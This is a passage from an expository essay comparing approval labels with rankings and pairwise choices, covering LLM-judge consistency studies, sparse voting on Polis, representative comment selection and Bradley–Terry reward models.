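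If voters' labels stay fixed when a candidate drops out, the average number of approvals per ballot must fall by the share of voters who approved that candidate. For example, if voters approve an average of 2.5 candidates and one approved by 20% of them drops out, the average must fall to 2.3. If it stays at 2.5, voters have added, on net, one approval for every five ballots. But an average of 2.3 would not prove that the labels stayed fixed, since some voters might have added approvals while others withdrew them. A researcher would also need to compare the approvals of each remaining candidate.

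Comparing two elections from different years is a poor test of consistency, because the candidates and people's opinions of them have both changed. An unofficial ballot allows a better test, because researchers can give randomly chosen voters a list with one name missing. But voters who have followed the campaign will still have the missing candidate in mind and may judge the others against her. The experiment could therefore make voters' cut-offs look steadier than they would be if she had never run.

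Changing the grading scale is a different test from changing the candidate set. Suppose 100 voters grade two candidates as good, fair or poor. A gets 40 goods and 60 poors, while B gets 30 goods, 30 fairs and 40 poors. If the voters who say "fair" would approve on a two-level ballot, B wins by 60 to 40. If they would disapprove, A wins by 40 to 30. Results on the two scales can therefore differ because of where voters place the middle grade, even with the same candidates.

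Strategic voting also complicates these records. People have less reason to vote strategically on an unofficial ballot, since it elects nobody, but some may fill it in as they would a real one. So even if voters change their approvals when a candidate withdraws, the same change might not occur among paid raters, who mostly have no reason to be strategic.

Voters may also know the candidates far better than a paid rater knows a document they have just opened. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou describe a study of California ballot initiatives, where voters accept or reject each proposal separately. Framing changed support for little-known proposals, but vigorous campaigning greatly reduced the effect. If familiarity also makes labels less sensitive to changes in the list of candidates, approvals of famous politicians will be more consistent than approvals of unfamiliar documents.

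## Comparisons of absolute labels with rankings and pairwise choices

To compare approval labels with other formats, we need raters to judge the same candidates in two formats. Most researchers who have done this used responses written by language models, often with other language models as judges. They usually call a label absolute if the rater gives it to one response at a time, whether or not her cut-off is absolute in the earlier sense. Nearly all of these labels are graded, for example from 1 to 7, so we have to work out separately how the results would change with only two levels.

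### Ratings and choices for the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the small language model Alpaca-7B write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each response from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of responses to the same instruction. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. For 500 of the pairs, 13 crowd workers gave ratings and another 13 chose the better response or called the two equal.

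The researchers then compared each choice with the order the ratings implied. The two differed in 58% of the machine's comparisons and 59% of the human ones, but most of these differences were not contradictions.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 42,000 pairs | Crowd workers, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats give the same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 49.1% | 45.0% |
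| The formats give opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Reversals are fairly rare in the table because ties are so common. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, the winners were opposite 38% of the time for the machine and 34% for the workers, while chance would give 50%. If the two formats were unrelated but produced the same shares of ties and wins, they would still agree on 38% of the machine's pairs and 33% of the workers', which is only a little below the actual agreement.

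The format alone probably can't explain such poor agreement. Five responses by one small model to one instruction are often about equally good, so a second judgement in the same format might also differ from the first. When a fourth worker compared the same pairs as three others, she agreed with their majority only 63% of the time, even with half credit when only she or the majority said "equal". Different workers also gave the ratings and the choices, so the human figures reflect differences between people as well as between formats. But in a small check with GPT-4 as the judge, the formats still disagreed on 50% of pairs.

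Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for two responses shown side by side, on the same scale of 1 to 7. These ratings implied a different order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since the scale was the same, the difference between rating and choosing can't explain the disagreement. Seeing the other response may have changed the ratings, but to say how much, we would need to know how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree.

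The format can also change which training method looks better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Workers then judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

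| | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose the better response | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Workers rate each response | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but their evidence is much stronger for choices than for ratings. Training on choices had a clear advantage when workers chose. When workers rated, training on ratings led by only 0.7 points, or about four responses out of 553, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that training on choices had a large advantage when workers chose, which disappeared when they rated.

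### The cost of two levels

About 80% of the ratings in that study were above 4, the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater approves every response she would rate above 4, and so approves each one with probability 0.8. If her two labels are independent, she approves both responses in a pair with probability 0.64 and neither with probability 0.04. Her labels therefore tie on 68% of pairs.

If a rater approves a share p of responses, the share of pairs that tie, meaning both responses get the same label, is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest when p is 0.5, where half of all pairs tie. If the rater instead used each level of a seven-point scale equally often, only one pair in seven would tie.

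Some prompts are easier than others, so the labels are unlikely to be independent, and this dependence makes ties more common. Suppose the rater approves every response to half the prompts and 60% of the responses to the rest. She still approves 80% overall, but her labels tie on every pair from the easy prompts and on 52% of pairs from the others, or 76% of all pairs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-5's scores for responses to 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores, and differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%.

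Judges often make little use of the extra levels on a longer scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo's seven-point ratings tied on 57% of pairs. Landesberg let GPT-5 give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of similar responses, close to the rate for our approving rater. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores bunch near the top of the scale and that some judges give even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), coarse five-point scales lead to cases where a response with a lower score beats a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison.

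Reducing grades to approvals can also make a rater look more consistent without improving her judgement. With a single cut-off, her approvals can't reverse the order of her grades. If her grades favour A but she chooses B in a direct comparison, her approvals will either favour A too, which preserves the reversal, or tie, which removes it. The conversion can't create new reversals. A rater who approved everything would have none. A low reversal rate is therefore good evidence of consistency only if the labels still distinguish better responses from worse ones.

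### Irrelevant features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied how easily style can change a judge's verdict. The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They compared pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts.

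When the judges evaluated each pair again, the previous loser won about 35% of the time if they chose between the two directly, but only about 9% of the time if they scored each one separately from 1 to 7. The figures were similar for all three styles and all four judges.

Some of these flips may have been reasonable, because MT-Bench mostly lacks agreed right answers for this purpose and o3-mini may have improved the older models' responses when it edited them. But that would not explain why scores flipped so much less often than choices.

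One possible explanation is that the scores were less sensitive. The researchers also tested 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check. When both responses followed every instruction but one had a distracting style, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and the choices in only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct, because the judges had been told to consider only formatting. Even so, scores that tie this often will rarely flip.

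A further test suggests that insensitivity is not the whole explanation. GPT-4 wrote responses that broke one, two or all three formatting instructions, along with assertive versions of them. Without the assertive tone, the two large judges could usually tell which response followed the instructions, whether they compared responses in pairs or scored them separately. When the flawed response was assertive, their pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of their scores hardly changed, even though the scores were sensitive enough to reflect a broken instruction.

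This is good evidence that separate scores can be more robust. But a missing keyword or the wrong number of paragraphs is an unusually clear fault, and Tripathi and colleagues tested only assertiveness this way. Judges may have more trouble separating style from substance when they score an essay.

In other cases, scores show no bias only because they are too coarse to reveal it. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes tests of models that judge recorded speech. Making recordings louder did not change the scores one model gave them separately, but the model chose the louder version in 59% of direct comparisons.

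### Near-equal scores and unstable choices

Pairwise choices can also change when the responses stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge two responses to each of 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and scored each response separately 50 times on a ten-point scale.

On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. The rate was 2.9% for 14 of the tasks and 23.6% for the other 15. On the worst task, 56% of one judge's verdicts differed from its most common one. The rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

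The average scores of the two responses typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice makes judges name winners even when their own scores give little evidence of a difference.

But these close scores are averages over 50 trials, and single scores are noisy too. Yagubyan estimates that repeated scores of the same response have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If one response is better by 0.36 points on average and the errors follow a bell curve, two single scores would put the pair in the wrong order about a third of the time, ignoring rounding, which would turn many of those errors into ties. So the study gives no reason to think that a single round of separate scores would order these responses more reliably than a single choice.

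There are other reasons for caution. Both judges and both models that wrote the responses came from OpenAI, and GPT-4o-mini judged some of its own responses. The responses were deliberately close in quality, which makes flips more likely. Turning off the added randomness in the judges' output cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge can give two responses the same score and still be able to tell them apart. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats and compared the results with reference scores from an existing data set.

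| | Separate scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where one had a higher reference score. When it compared the two responses directly, it chose correctly in 78.5% of these pairs, so its scores had left out a good deal of information that it could use when it saw both. Its accuracy ranged from 66% on pairs with close reference scores to 94% on pairs with scores far apart.

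The advantage of pairwise choices is not universal. When Landesberg accounted for the number of tokens and used every possible comparison to pick the best of four responses, the pairwise method did worse than separate scores. Some of the reference scores may also be wrong. Still, the advantage counts strongly against treating all the extra decisions in pairwise judging as noise.

The remaining instability matters more for some pairs than for others. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking. Putting two almost equally good responses in the wrong order does little harm, while ranking a bad response above a good one is rarer but much more serious.

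Evidence from people also favours comparisons for recovering an order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the formats for aesthetic judgements. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 with separate ratings. Annotators also used the rating scale differently, with average ratings from 2.30 to 3.65 and between 10% and 81% of their ratings at either end of the scale. If each annotator approved everything they rated above 3, differences in their approvals would partly reflect how strict they were, as with the differing cut-offs in earlier sections.

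### Adding and removing options

None of the comparisons so far directly tests whether two candidates keep their order when others are added or removed. Researchers who study this property in language models usually call it independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), although it is closer to consistency across candidate sets than to Arrow's condition of the same name.

In an early test, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to rank the four options in 1,140 multiple-choice questions, then removed one option and asked for a ranking of the other three. They scored the similarity of the two rankings from 0 to 100. When they removed a random wrong answer, average scores ranged from 66 for Llama 3 70B to 81 for GPT-4o. Removing the correct answer changed the rankings more, but the correct answer is not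 an irrelevant option.

These scores are worse than they may look. The measure counts the edits needed to turn one ranking into the other. If moving an option takes one deletion and one insertion, a random reordering of three options would score about 67 on average. However, removing an option also changes the positions of the others, and Zhao and colleagues found that the models' preferences often depended on position. When the researchers swapped two options, the models kept their preference in only 67% to 83% of cases.

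Tripathi and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two Llama 3 models. Each model ranked responses A and B together with a third response, then ranked A and B again with a different third response in the same position. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one when the third response came last, and in 17.0% and 13.5% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be random, since Yagubyan's judges also changed their verdicts on identical pairs.

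More recent work suggests the problem persists. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests six conditions for rational choice and reports that models did worst on IIA. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes similar changes when models answer survey questions. In one illustration, removing the option "not at all important" from a question about family lowers the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75% and raises that of "not very important" from 7% to 15%, even though the removed option had almost no probability. The two remaining answers keep their order, but the odds between them fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

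*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is the study closest to approval labels. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. Most texts were user requests, such as questions to a bank, and the options were possible topics. For each text, they measured the odds between the correct option and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option.

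Every kind of added option, including topics unrelated to the text, shifted these odds by more than they varied between repeated runs. The effect grew with the length of the list. A typical shift of 0.3 in the logarithm of the odds would turn a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%, which rarely changes the top choice. In the banking data, the top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases for most added options, and in 15% when the new option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer.

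The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Adding options now had almost no effect on the odds. But picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, the yes-or-no method was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% for choosing from the list.

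Jev was less accurate because it judged each option without comparing it to the others. Coarse labels can't explain this loss, because Jev returned a probability for each yes-or-no question, and the top probabilities tied in only 3.9% of calls. Recording only "yes" or "no" would discard those probabilities and produce many more ties.

The absolute labels here were more consistent but less discriminating. The consistency came from judging each option in isolation. Rajput and colleagues found that even 128 unrelated questions in the same call had almost no effect on Jev's answers. A judge that never sees the other candidates can't move its cut-off in response to them, whether it gives approvals or scores out of 100. The models that showed threshold priming gave separate grades, but only after seeing the whole batch.

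Candidates are harder to isolate from one another when people judge them. Interviewers and speed daters saw one candidate at a time, but earlier candidates still affected their decisions. We can't assume that separate yes-or-no questions would make human labels as consistent as Jev's. Jev's task also had right answers, so the 8.7-point loss may not carry over to questions of taste.

Existing human data could help measure how much of the preference order is lost when labels have only two levels. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides ratings from 1 to 5 for 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 ratings per response, as well as pairwise preferences. Researchers could turn the ratings into approvals at different cut-offs and check how often the approval counts agree with the pairwise majorities. This would not test consistency across candidate sets.

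## How sparse labels affect the collective order

Raters seldom judge every candidate. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) gives three reasons for this on websites where people judge one another's ideas: participants come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and eventually there are too many ideas for anyone to read. So even if raters never move their cut-offs, an organizer has to estimate the group's order from a small part of the labels they would give if they judged every candidate.

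### One candidate at a time

Approval labels have the advantage that no rater has to see both candidates. If 100 randomly chosen raters judge only A and another 100 judge only B, the two samples give an estimate of each candidate's approval share, and so of their order.

Many ways of combining rankings need much more. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, ask which rules still work if each voter ranks only some of the candidates, even with an unlimited number of voters. Their construction gives this example when there are three candidates:

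| | Half the voters rank | The other half rank | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electorate | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Second electorate | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

Every pair of candidates ties in both electorates, so showing voters two candidates at a time can't reveal which electorate they belong to. Yet A has half the first places in one and none in the other. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove that the same problem arises with any number of candidates. Even if voters rank every set that leaves out one candidate, no method can reliably find the candidate with the most first places, and in the worst case none does better than a random guess. The same is true of finding the winner under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.

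The Borda count can be computed from pairwise comparisons alone, because it adds up a candidate's wins over each rival. But k-approval, where each rater approves her best k candidates, requires raters to see the full list. This follows from a general result by Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz about rules that award points by position. For example, a rater who has read ten of 100 documents can't say which of the ten are among her best eight overall. If each rater sees only one candidate, she can approve it only by an absolute cut-off.

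Approval labels have only a limited advantage over the Borda count. With the same number of labels, an organizer can estimate a candidate's Borda score from random pairs about as precisely as its approval share. But when a new candidate joins, Borda scores also depend on comparisons with that candidate, so the old comparisons alone no longer estimate them. Old approval labels remain usable as long as the cut-offs haven't moved.

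### How many labels it takes

Suppose 60% of all raters would approve A and 55% would approve B. If n random raters judge A and n others judge B, the standard error of the difference in observed approval rates, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n). Each candidate needs about 780 labels for the five-point gap to be twice the standard error.

The table shows what happens with fewer labels if a coin toss settles ties. In the last column, an organizer collects two separate sets of labels and compares the orders they produce.

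| Labels per candidate | Chance of the wrong order | Chance that two rounds disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 48% |
| 100 | 24% | 36% |
| 300 | 11% | 19% |
| 780 | 2% | 4% |

Such reversals can look like a failure of IIA. Suppose a company collects 100 labels for each candidate with C in the set, then removes C and collects 100 new labels for each remaining candidate. The order of A and B will differ between the rounds 36% of the time, even if C has no effect on how anyone labels them. To find out how many of the reversals are due to chance, the company would have to repeat rounds with the set unchanged.

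Halving the gap between two candidates' approval rates roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell them apart. Separating 60% from 59% by two standard errors takes about 19,000 labels per candidate.

Comparing two candidates takes fewer labels when the same raters judge both, although approval labels allow each rater to see only one. Suppose 10% of raters would approve only A, 5% would approve only B, and the other 85% would give both the same label. Those ties don't change either candidate's lead, so they add no noise to it. About 240 raters are then enough, which means 480 labels instead of 1,560.

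In a long list, chance distorts the top of the ranking most. If 100 comments each have three labels and a true approval rate of 50%, about a dozen will receive three approvals. Those comments will probably rank above one that 90 out of 100 people approved.

### When different raters judge different candidates

These calculations assume that a random sample of raters judges each candidate. Suppose instead that lenient raters mostly see A and strict raters mostly see B.

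| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lenient raters who approve | 80% | 85% |
| Share of strict raters who approve | 40% | 45% |
| Approval share if half of each candidate's raters are lenient | 60% | 65% |
| Approval share if 90% of A's raters are lenient and 90% of B's are strict | 76% | 49% |

Both kinds of rater approve B more often than A, yet A leads by 27 points overall. Collecting more labels the same way would only increase confidence in the wrong order.

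Adding a candidate can also change who judges the others. If raters choose what to read, and a new candidate C attracts all of A's lenient raters, only strict raters are left to judge A. A's approval share falls from 76% to 40%, putting B ahead with 49%. This happens to be the right order, but it depended on C even though no rater's opinion or cut-off changed.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives scientific peer review as a case where this may happen. Editors send papers to reviewers with the relevant expertise, and some reviewers may prefer to review excellent papers while others prefer ones that are easy to reject. The paper studies numerical scores, and proves that adjusting each voter's scores without looking at anyone else's can't reliably solve the problem. The difficulty is at least as great with approvals. A reviewer who approves two papers out of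 ten may be strict, or she may have had eight poor papers. Her labels alone aren't enough to tell which, so models that correct for leniency need papers that several reviewers have judged. Assigning papers at random avoids the bias without a model, though it may send them to people who can't understand them.

Sparse labels also give dishonest raters more power. If no honest rater has judged a comment, one dishonest rater can give it an approval share of 100%. Allouah and colleagues show that neither an average nor a median limits a single voter's influence enough, and they design a method that caps how far any voter can move a candidate's score.

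### When a missing label counts as disapproval

Suppose a website has 1,000 raters. It shows A to 100 of them, of whom 60 approve, and B to 500, of whom 150 approve.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval count | 60 | 150 |
| Share of those who judged it | 60% | 30% |
| Share if missing labels count as disapproval | 6% | 15% |

Counting missing labels as disapproval puts B ahead, mostly because five times as many people saw it. A site that ranks comments by total likes treats missing labels the same way. This treatment is harmless if every candidate has the same number of judges, because all the shares then shrink by the same factor. Otherwise, a new candidate that draws readers away from A will lower A's count relative to B's, which may reverse their order.

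Ignoring missing labels can also mislead. The 60% figure describes all 1,000 raters only if the other 900 would have approved A at about the same rate. From the labels alone, A's true share could be anything from 6% to 96%. *Two-Way Latent Grouping Model for User Preference Prediction* (2012) uses votes from the British parliament in 1997, about 40% of which were missing because members were absent or had tactical reasons not to take a side. These missing votes are unlikely to resemble the rest. If members tend to stay away from bills that they dislike but don't want to oppose openly, the share of yes votes will overstate support.

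### Polis

Polis is an open-source website that governments use to consult the public. Participants write short comments, and the site shows them one another's comments, one at a time, to agree with, disagree with or pass on. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber, with close to 2,000 participants. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants submitted 197 comments and each voted on an average of 10.57, or about 5% of them.

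If those votes had been spread evenly, each comment would have received a little over 100. Two comments with true shares of 60% and 55% would then come out in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. Far fewer people would have judged any given pair, only about five if everyone had voted on about ten or eleven random comments. In practice, the votes were probably less even. Small and colleagues note that early comments collect more votes because more people can see them. Moderators also removed about half the comments, some for repeating earlier views.

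When Polis estimates the share of people who agree with a comment, it ignores missing votes but adds one agreement and two votes to the totals, so a comment with no votes starts at 50%. This reduces the advantage of comments with very few votes but doesn't remove it. Three agreements out of three votes give an estimate of 80%, while 70 out of 100 give about 70%.

Passes count as votes in this estimate. A comment with 40 agreements, 10 disagreements and 50 passes gets about 40%, while one with 40 agreements, 40 disagreements and no passes gets 50%. The second comment ranks higher, even though opinion on it is evenly split and 80% of those who took a side on the first agreed with it.

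Polis also draws a map that places people with similar votes close together. To do this, it replaces each missing vote with the comment's average vote. This leaves the average unchanged but pulls people who voted on few comments towards the centre. To compensate, Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outwards. Someone who voted on 10 of 197 comments ends up about 4.4 times as far from the centre. Grossi objects that filling in votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

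The map can also affect the order of comments, because Polis uses it to sort participants into groups. One of Polis's rankings multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees with a comment, so a comment needs support in every group to rank highly. Suppose participants form four equal blocks. Comment A has the agreement of everyone in blocks 1 and 2 and 20% of blocks 3 and 4. Half of every block agrees with comment B. The table leaves out the small adjustment for comments with few votes.

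| Groups | A's shares | B's shares | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 1 and 2; blocks 3 and 4 | 100%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Blocks 1 and 3; blocks 2 and 4 | 60%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 |

New comments that divide people differently could change the groups and so put A ahead of B, without anyone changing their vote on either. The ranking has a good purpose, protecting minorities, but it isn't consistent across candidate sets even when the labels are complete.

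### Choosing a representative set of comments

A plain approval count has the opposite problem. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the comments with the most approvals all come from the first set. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues therefore look for a method that picks a fixed number of comments, k, to represent everyone. At a minimum, they require that if at least 1/k of participants all approve the same comment, at least one of those participants must approve a comment in the chosen set.

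Approval shares alone aren't enough to choose a set of k comments that represents the participants. Suppose k is 2, half the participants approve only comment X, and the other half approve only comments Y and Z. Each comment then has a 50% approval share, but choosing Y and Z would leave half the participants without a comment they approve, so the set must include X. We can learn that Y and Z have the same supporters only from participants who have judged at least two of the three comments.

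Now suppose that X, Y and Z are hidden among many comments that nobody approves, and that the organizer must decide in advance which pairs to ask about. Even if each question reveals the whole population's labels for that pair, a plan that covers one pair in 18 has at most a 1 in 6 chance of including XY, XZ or YZ. If it misses all three, the organizer can only pick two of the three comments at random, and X will be among them two-thirds of the time. The plan therefore succeeds with probability at most 5/6. With 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and this total grows with the square of the number of comments.

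For larger sets, the researchers found cases where the number of questions a fixed plan needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would then multiply the questions by about 2,000. These worst cases were built to be difficult, so a real consultation might need far fewer questions.

An organizer who can adapt has an easier task. In the example, she can first find the three comments that anyone approves, and then ask people about those three together. The general algorithm gives each participant 1 point for the first comment in the set that she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the example, X and Y score 1 point per participant on average, while Y and Z score only 0.75. The algorithm works as follows:

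1. Start with any k comments.
2. Show new participants all k, together with some of the others, until every other comment has had enough votes.
3. Add the comment that would raise the average score most, and drop the one whose loss costs least.
4. Repeat until no comment would add much.

The number of participants needed for the guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it is still impractically large. The theorem's formula requires about 4.3 billion participants to choose 5 comments from 197 with 95% certainty when each participant votes on 20.

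Halpern, Kehne and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs fewer votes because it reuses old ones and shows promising comments more often. They used 13 Polis consultations with between 87 and 1,000 voters, showed each voter 20 comments, and chose sets of 5, 7 and 10 comments. The new version met their test of fair representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most approved comments met it in only 62%, even with every vote available. The test is stricter than the definition of fairness, so a set that fails it may still be fair.

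In discussions from two political forums on Reddit, about 25% of voters approved at most one of the ten most approved comments. An algorithm that maximized the points with complete information reduced this share to less than 10%. The version that uses fewer votes came close to that result when each person voted on 20 of the 2,135 comments.

There are two reasons to be careful with the Polis results. Most of the votes were missing, so the researchers filled them in with a statistical model before the test, and a model's predictions are probably more orderly than people's opinions. They also removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because these make fair representation too easy. Counting approvals would probably have done better if they had kept those comments.

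Choosing a representative set also deliberately gives up consistency across candidate sets. Suppose ten participants vote on three comments, two of which will be chosen. Participants 1 to 5 approve A, and 8 to 10 approve B. If participants 1 to 7 approve the third comment, the pair with the most points is that comment and B, because A's supporters already have a comment they approve. If participants 7 to 10 approve it instead, the pair with the most points is that comment and A. Whether A or B is chosen depends on the third comment, although their approval counts are 5 and 3 in both cases. This seems right for a summary of a debate, though it would be odd in a ranking by quality.

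### When some labels are wrong

People who answer many questions may also press the wrong button. If every label has the same chance p of being flipped, a true approval share s is measured as p + (1 − 2p)s on average. With p at 10%, shares of 60% and 55% become 58% and 54%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, so separating the two shares by two standard errors takes about 1,230 labels each instead of 780.

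Labeling errors can reverse the order if they are more common for some candidates than for others. Suppose A is a long document that raters misread 30% of the time, giving the opposite label when they do, and B is a short one that they always understand. A's approval share would fall from 60% to 54%, behind B's 55%. Collecting more labels would not correct the order.

Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, study random errors when the aim is to choose a set of comments so that as many people as possible approve at least one. They compensate for errors by asking the same question repeatedly. For the Taiwanese data and a 10% error rate, their guarantee would require asking every question 32 times. The guarantee also assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, which is doubtful for a person who misunderstood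 the question or remembers her last answer.

Their algorithms did much better in tests than the guarantees suggest. The table compares how many people they covered with how many they covered when given complete and accurate labels. The tests used 18 Polis consultations, again with missing votes filled in, and 100 artificial ones.

| Labels | Coverage compared with complete, accurate labels |
|---|---|
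| About 20 per person, accurate | 85–95% |
| Complete, 10% flipped | 95–97% |
| About 20 per person, 10% flipped | 70–80% |
| About 100 per person, 10% flipped | 85–95% |

These results are encouraging for anyone who needs a diverse set, but they provide little evidence about the order of individual comments. Many different sets can cover nearly the same number of people, so an algorithm may choose a set with good coverage and still get the order of two comments wrong.

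### Showing people the promising candidates

Adaptive display saves labels by collecting few of them on candidates that nobody likes. Polis now uses it, but didn't in the Uber consultation. *Comment Routing*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the site favours comments that are new, may build consensus, or help to place people on the map. It shows comments less if people often pass on them. The organization acknowledges a debate about whether this penalizes experts, whose technical language may lead people to pass.

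These choices make a comment's exposure depend on earlier votes. In Small and colleagues' formula, a comment's chance of appearing is proportional to the square of its estimated share of agreement, among other factors. Suppose two comments each have 15 votes and no passes, but one has 10 agreements and the other has 5. If they are otherwise identical, the first will appear about 3.4 times as often. If the difference in agreement was due to chance, the second comment will then get fewer new votes that could correct its estimate.

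Using early votes to decide how often a comment is shown can bias its approval share as well as its vote count. Suppose a site shows each comment to one person, and then to a second only if the first approved. For a comment with a true share of 50%, the recorded share is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. Polis is much less extreme. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any comment that moderators accept may appear to any participant at any time, so comments with early disapprovals still collect some votes.

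A new comment can also draw attention away from A and B and change their weights, so it may affect who judges them. If taxi drivers mostly arrive on Monday and Uber drivers on Friday, a comment shown mainly on Monday will have a different audience from one shown mainly on Friday. Early voters can exploit this too, since their votes influence which comments later voters see. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues mention this as a reason some organizers may prefer a fixed plan.

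Raters whose cut-off depends on the other comments they see would cause another problem. The algorithm for representative sets always shows new comments next to the current best ones. Its guarantees assume that people approve the same comments whatever else they see, but the experiments on threshold priming suggest that seeing strong comments may make raters stricter. A promising comment could then lose approvals because the algorithm had singled it out.

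Adaptive display can save enough labels to be worth keeping for some purposes. Collecting 780 labels for each of the 197 comments would take about 154,000 labels. An organizer could instead collect 50 labels for each comment, pick the ten with the highest shares, and then collect 780 new labels for each of those from randomly chosen participants. This takes fewer than 18,000 labels. If she uses only the new labels for the final order, luck in the first round can't bias it, but a good comment may have missed the top ten by bad luck, and the order of the other 187 will be rough. The method also requires participants to judge ten strong comments by the same standard they would apply to all 197.

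## Preference models fitted to approval labels

Companies that train language models can't ask people about every response a model might write, so they fit a reward model to the labels they have and rely on its scores for the rest. In the usual design, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a language model converts one prompt and one response into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and a final layer combines these into a single score.

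Once trained, the reward model scores each response without using the others, so it ranks A and B in the same order whether or not C is on the list. This is true whichever kind of label the trainers used, so it isn't a reason to prefer approvals. But the order may still depend on which responses people labelled for training, so the more important test is whether it stays the same when those responses change.

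Training data often includes more than two responses to the same prompt. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of a project in which each labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

### One group of raters, two orders

Of the five raters from the first section, three prefer A to B and B to C, and two prefer B to C and C to A. If trainers compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time, and A's Bradley–Terry score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

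Now suppose they collect equally many comparisons of all three pairs. The best-fitting scores make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If we set C's score at 0, A gets 1.24 and B gets 1.55, so B comes first.

| | Raters who agree | Model trained on A and B only | Model trained on all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| A is better than C | 60% | – | 78% |
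| B is better than C | 100% | – | 82% |

No three scores can match all three percentages. A beats B as often as it beats C, so B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. The best-fitting scores put A and B in the wrong order. Xiao and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry model orders responses by their Borda counts, so this is the same reversal as in the first section. More data wouldn't help, because the percentages already describe all five raters exactly.

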